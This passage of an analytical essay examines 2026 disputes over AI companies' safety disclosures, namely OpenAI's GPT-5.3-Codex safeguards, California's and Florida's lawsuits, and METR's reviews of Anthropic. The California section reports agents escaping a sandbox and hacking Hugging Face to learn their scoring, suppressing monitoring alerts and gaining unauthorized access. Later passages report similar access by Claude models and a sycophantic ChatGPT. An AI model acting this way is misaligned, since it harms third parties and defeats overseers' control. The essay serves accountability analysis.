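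Enforcing frameworks strictly could also make companies less candid. Anthropic finished its tests three days late in 2024, which counted as late only because it had promised to test every three months. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. If regulators fined companies for every missed deadline, a developer that promised to test "regularly" would be safer than one that committed to a specific interval. Regulators could reduce this effect by reserving large penalties for breaches that a company hides and being more lenient about those it reports promptly. SB 53 allows some of this, because the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, but a company's lawyers may still advise it to promise as little as possible.

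A company can also be consistent and still be dangerous. It could publish every test result, announce that its model had crossed a critical threshold, and release the model with weak safeguards that it described accurately. An insider who warned that people would die might well be right, even though the company had concealed nothing.

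## Recent disputes over what companies disclosed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each faced claims that their public statements about risks were incomplete or wrong. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework. The attorneys general of Florida and California sued OpenAI over its safety promises, and METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with its internal version. As far as is publicly known, no employee started any of these disputes, although both lawsuits quote insiders.

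### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for such models against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

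OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the system card published with the model, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this ability, so it argued that the safeguards were unnecessary rather than claiming to have them.

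| | If the model had long-range autonomy | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Every model with a "high" cyber rating needs the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| Only models that also have long-range autonomy need them | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both the wording and the model. The Midas Project's reading of the wording is simpler, because it requires nothing beyond a "high" rating. OpenAI's own account also suggests that readers could not easily have found the further condition before the system card appeared. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was making excuses for not having followed its plan or updated it in time.

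OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense. Safeguards against misalignment protect people from the model itself, while misuse by its users is handled by other safeguards. A skilled hacking model that stops for instructions every few minutes has few chances to start an attack by itself. But many agents that each work briefly could carry out a long attack together if they shared notes.

The evidence about the model is also disputed. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt but not proof, since even the best model could fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. In its framework, OpenAI treated long-range autonomy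 as a subject for research and set no threshold for it, so outsiders had no fixed level to compare the results with.

If the text is ambiguous, a court would have no obvious way to settle its meaning. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. That would favor the Midas Project, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. But a safety framework is not an ordinary contract, and judges tend to read unclear rules narrowly when a penalty depends on them.

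Even a sincere misreading would give OpenAI only a partial defense under SB 53. The good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it could not excuse a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could also argue that SB 53 binds it only to the separate framework it wrote for legal compliance, if that document was already in force.

The case for concealment was weak whichever reading of the framework is right, because OpenAI published the "high" rating, its interpretation of the framework and its conclusion about autonomy. The Midas Project could therefore make its accusation without an insider. An insider could still reveal when OpenAI adopted its interpretation. It would help the company if staff had written in a 2025 email that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, but it would be very damaging if they had written in the week before the release that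 the safeguards were not ready and asked for a way around them.

According to Nolan, penalties could reach millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office told her it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and hacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI said it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it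 days later.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how it controlled them (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta says happened | Evidence that could settle it |
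|---|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped | Logs of alerts, and messages showing who read them |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to contain the models | Agents escaped from a flawed environment, and OpenAI already had evidence that its safeguards were too weak | Security reviews from before July |
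| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed some of the safeguards in its public models during training and experiments | The full wording of the promise |

The first column gives Bonta's summary of OpenAI's promises, but a court would look closely at the original words. A promise of "constant" oversight would be false if nobody watched the agents for a weekend. If OpenAI said only that it monitored its tests, the statement could be true even if the monitoring missed nearly everything.

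The charge about removing safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because developers commonly switch them off to find out what a model can do, as Anthropic does in its cybersecurity tests. But the sandbox then becomes much more important, because it may be one of the few things keeping the model off the internet. OpenAI's assurances about isolation therefore probably matter more to the case than its assurances about safeguards in general.

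The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If staff saw that agents had escaped and executives kept promising strict control, OpenAI concealed a risk. If nobody noticed the alerts, the promise was wrong and the monitoring was poor, but OpenAI may have believed what it said. OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face supports its defense against a charge of lying about that attack, but it is also strong evidence of weak monitoring.

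Bonta also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but the details needed to interpret it are not public. A loss of control could be an agent opening a forbidden web page or one breaking into a hospital's records. It also matters when the cases happened and when OpenAI learned of them. If 60 of them happened before OpenAI promised strict control, and the people who approved the promise knew about them, the promise would be very hard to defend. The cases would show poor monitoring rather than concealment if OpenAI found most of them in August while searching old logs.

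Some incidents that came to light after the attack are easier to assess. Bonta mentions unauthorized access to foreign government databases containing health information, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems in which agents gained administrator-level access. As Boone notes, OpenAI also reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta uses that disclosure against the company. It cannot prove what executives knew in July, but it can support his argument that the danger continues.

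Bonta's office has had trouble getting the underlying records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. It may have good reasons to withhold some material, such as legal privilege or the security of its systems, but blog posts are a poor substitute for test logs. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to demand those logs, and a judge can decide whether OpenAI's objections are justified.

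Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their warning shows that people with inside knowledge were worried, but it is a forecast and does not reveal a hidden incident. It may also be of little use as evidence in a California court unless OpenAI had authorized those employees to speak for it.

The lawsuit has two legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but it doesn't have to show intent. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of many people. In 2017 a California appeals court applied nuisance law to companies that had promoted lead paint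 for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state could win on nuisance even if all of OpenAI's statements were accurate, so winning on that ground alone would not prove concealment.

The caption of the complaint does not list SB 53 beside these two grounds. Bonta could still rely on it, because a practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful competition. But there are several reasons to prefer the older law:

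- It does not require a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so it would be difficult to describe it as an incident that SB 53 required OpenAI to report.
- It covers statements OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.
- It has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53.
- A judge can order a company to change its practices, while SB 53's enforcement section provides mainly for fines.

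The size of the fines could be another reason. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53, but courts can count many more. In a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation. A judge would have discretion over how to count OpenAI's violations, and the total could be far smaller.

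OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It added that since the attack it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for finding and disclosing misaligned behavior. Anthropic's own incidents support the point about other developers. But Bonta's charge of deception concerns what OpenAI had promised before July. Most of the reply describes what the company did afterward, and problems at other developers have no bearing on whether its promises were true.

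### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Altman five months earlier over harm to ordinary users. In his *Complaint* (2026), Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous and marketed it as trustworthy and safe, including for teenagers. Like Bonta, he relies on a consumer protection law and public nuisance.

The public statements in this case are mostly advertisements. OpenAI has described safety as core to its mission, and its social media posts have presented ChatGPT as a way to manage a family's health care or a farm's records. Uthmeier complains that these advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

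Uthmeier's contrary evidence comes mainly from researchers, journalists and bereaved families. He cites a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news, and another in which people who used AI to diagnose an illness did no better than people who did not. Researchers posing as teenagers found that ChatGPT often gave a brief warning and then helped with drug use or self-harm. Uthmeier also describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him. Uthmeier also mentions a student who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before killing two people at Florida State University.

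The 45% figure combines several AI assistants, so it is not ChatGPT's own error rate. The chat logs in the families' cases show what ChatGPT told a particular person on a particular day, but not how often it behaves this way or what OpenAI knew when it published its advertisements.

Some of Uthmeier's evidence of what OpenAI knew is also public. He argues that the company must know that children under 13 use ChatGPT because so many reports have discussed it. Those reports make it easier to prove that OpenAI knew but harder to prove that it concealed the fact, since parents could read them too. An advertisement can still deceive people who haven't seen the reports.

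Some of the insider evidence that Uthmeier quotes concerns character and money. An unnamed board member told *The New Yorker* that Altman was "unconstrained by truth", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered turning the company into a for-profit business in a diary entry from 2017. Neither quotation identifies a danger that OpenAI hid. Courts usually do not let a plaintiff prove a particular lie by showing that someone is generally dishonest, and Brockman was writing five years before ChatGPT was released.

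An internal warning about ChatGPT's effect on users would be much stronger evidence, especially if it had reached the people who approved the advertisements. OpenAI disclosed one related warning in May 2025, when it said that some expert testers had felt an update to ChatGPT was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other results looked good. The update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The disclosure shows that OpenAI overruled a warning, but it also makes it difficult to claim that the company kept this warning secret after May 2025.

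Published categories of severe risk are little help in assessing Florida's claims. OpenAI's voluntary framework and SB 53 both concern mass harm, and SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. If ChatGPT contributed to 100 suicides in 100 different homes, the deaths would not meet either definition. OpenAI could therefore accurately report in a system card that a model was below every threshold, even if the model was unsafe for a depressed teenager.

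The old persuasion category would not help much either, because a chatbot that agrees with everything a suicidal person says may harm that person without changing their beliefs. An investigator would do better to compare the internal evidence with OpenAI's advertisements, its promises to parents and its published rules for how ChatGPT should behave.

Florida's consumer protection law is a better fit because it does not require a catastrophe. The state has to show that OpenAI's conduct was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It does not have to prove intent, although civil penalties depend on whether the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable, so what Altman knew and approved could matter.

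In its defense, OpenAI can cite ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. Uthmeier says the controls are inadequate because OpenAI does not require children to link their accounts to a parent's. A court might find that the notice adequately warned adults about wrong answers but did not warn parents about self-harm. Neither Florida's case nor California's appears to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December 2026.

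### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's dispute was milder, partly because the company had let its critic see some of the evidence. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, published by ai.rud.is in 2026, notes that the company had raised its risk estimate for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low".

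Anthropic based the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) on three claims: its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment remained. Those safeguards include monitoring, and an appendix describes automated systems that review what models have done inside the company, others that can block an action before it happens, and the limitations of both.

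METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

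Both sides concluded that the risk was low, but they gave different reasons, which an outsider who saw only the conclusion could miss. The difference will matter more as models improve. If the risk is low because current models have weak abilities, a more capable model could be dangerous even if Anthropic's monitoring stays as good as it is now.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not check it against the company's logs. Their criticism of the monitoring is quite convincing because it comes from examples Anthropic itself had recorded, but their agreement that the risk was low is less reassuring because they could not see anything the report had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion.

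Whether the public report was a half-truth depends on what it told readers about monitoring. Because Anthropic plainly knew about the examples it left out, an investigator would focus on whether the omission gave readers a false impression, and whether the company had marked it and had a legitimate reason for it. A detailed account of how a monitoring system fails could help someone evade it, but Anthropic might still have been able to say in general terms that the withheld examples made its monitoring look worse. METR's review now provides part of that disclosure, but METR did not publish it until about two months after the report.

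METR later made a deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, and METR itself thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

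In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. They disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold for automated research, because they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. That judgment is far short of proof, and two careful teams could honestly disagree about such a threshold. An insider who accused Anthropic of hiding that its models had crossed the threshold would need stronger evidence, such as a message in which the people who wrote the report admitted it.

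Outside reviewers can also get a company to correct its documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original criticism of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated version that reflected the changes it expected the company to make.

Sharing records with METR also exposed an error in one of Anthropic's disclosures. On July 30 the company announced that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found some that the search had missed, including one of a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

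The July announcement was therefore incomplete, but it was not concealment unless someone at Anthropic already knew about the fourth incident. Nobody has produced evidence of that. An engineer who had seen the January transcript could easily have concluded that executives were covering it up, and would have been reasonable to report that suspicion, even though the omission apparently resulted from a poor search.

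Anthropic's explanation of the incidents is more open to criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's letter to Congress described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning the error that had connected the tests to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Whether the letter was misleading when Anthropic sent it depends on what the company's researchers had concluded by then.

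### What each kind of evidence added

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | California | Florida | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Nothing public | A forecast from current and former employees | A board member's opinion of Altman | Nothing public |
| Company documents | The risk rating, the framework and OpenAI's reading of it | Safety promises and later incident reports | Advertisements and promises to parents | The public rating and description of monitoring |
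| Outside investigators | A comparison of published documents | METR's account of the attack | Academic tests and journalists' reports | METR's assessment of withheld examples |
| Legal compulsion | Nothing public | Limited replies to subpoenas | Diary entries that came out in another trial | Nothing public |

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, documents were enough to make a serious accusation because OpenAI had published both the rule and its reason for thinking the rule did not apply. Documents were much less useful for judging Anthropic's monitoring, because readers of the public report could see that Anthropic had withheld material but could not tell whether that material would have made the company look better or worse.

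METR's review is the best public evidence in any of the four disputes that an internal account was more worrying than the published one. But companies decide whether to give METR this kind of access, and one with more to hide might refuse or insist on redacting the result. METR also cannot question an executive under oath about who approved a statement.

In California's investigation, OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta that it had lost control in 80 incidents, but few details are public so far. The admission deserves more weight than an anonymous source's estimate because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number. To prove deception, Bonta still needs the dates of the incidents and the names of the people who knew about them.

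Insiders contributed the least in public, although one of them could have prompted a subpoena without anyone outside the attorney general's office knowing. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and many of their former colleagues must know where the company keeps the relevant logs. If an employee told Bonta's office the date of an ignored alert and which system recorded it, the office could request that exact record, and a blog post would be unlikely to satisfy the request.
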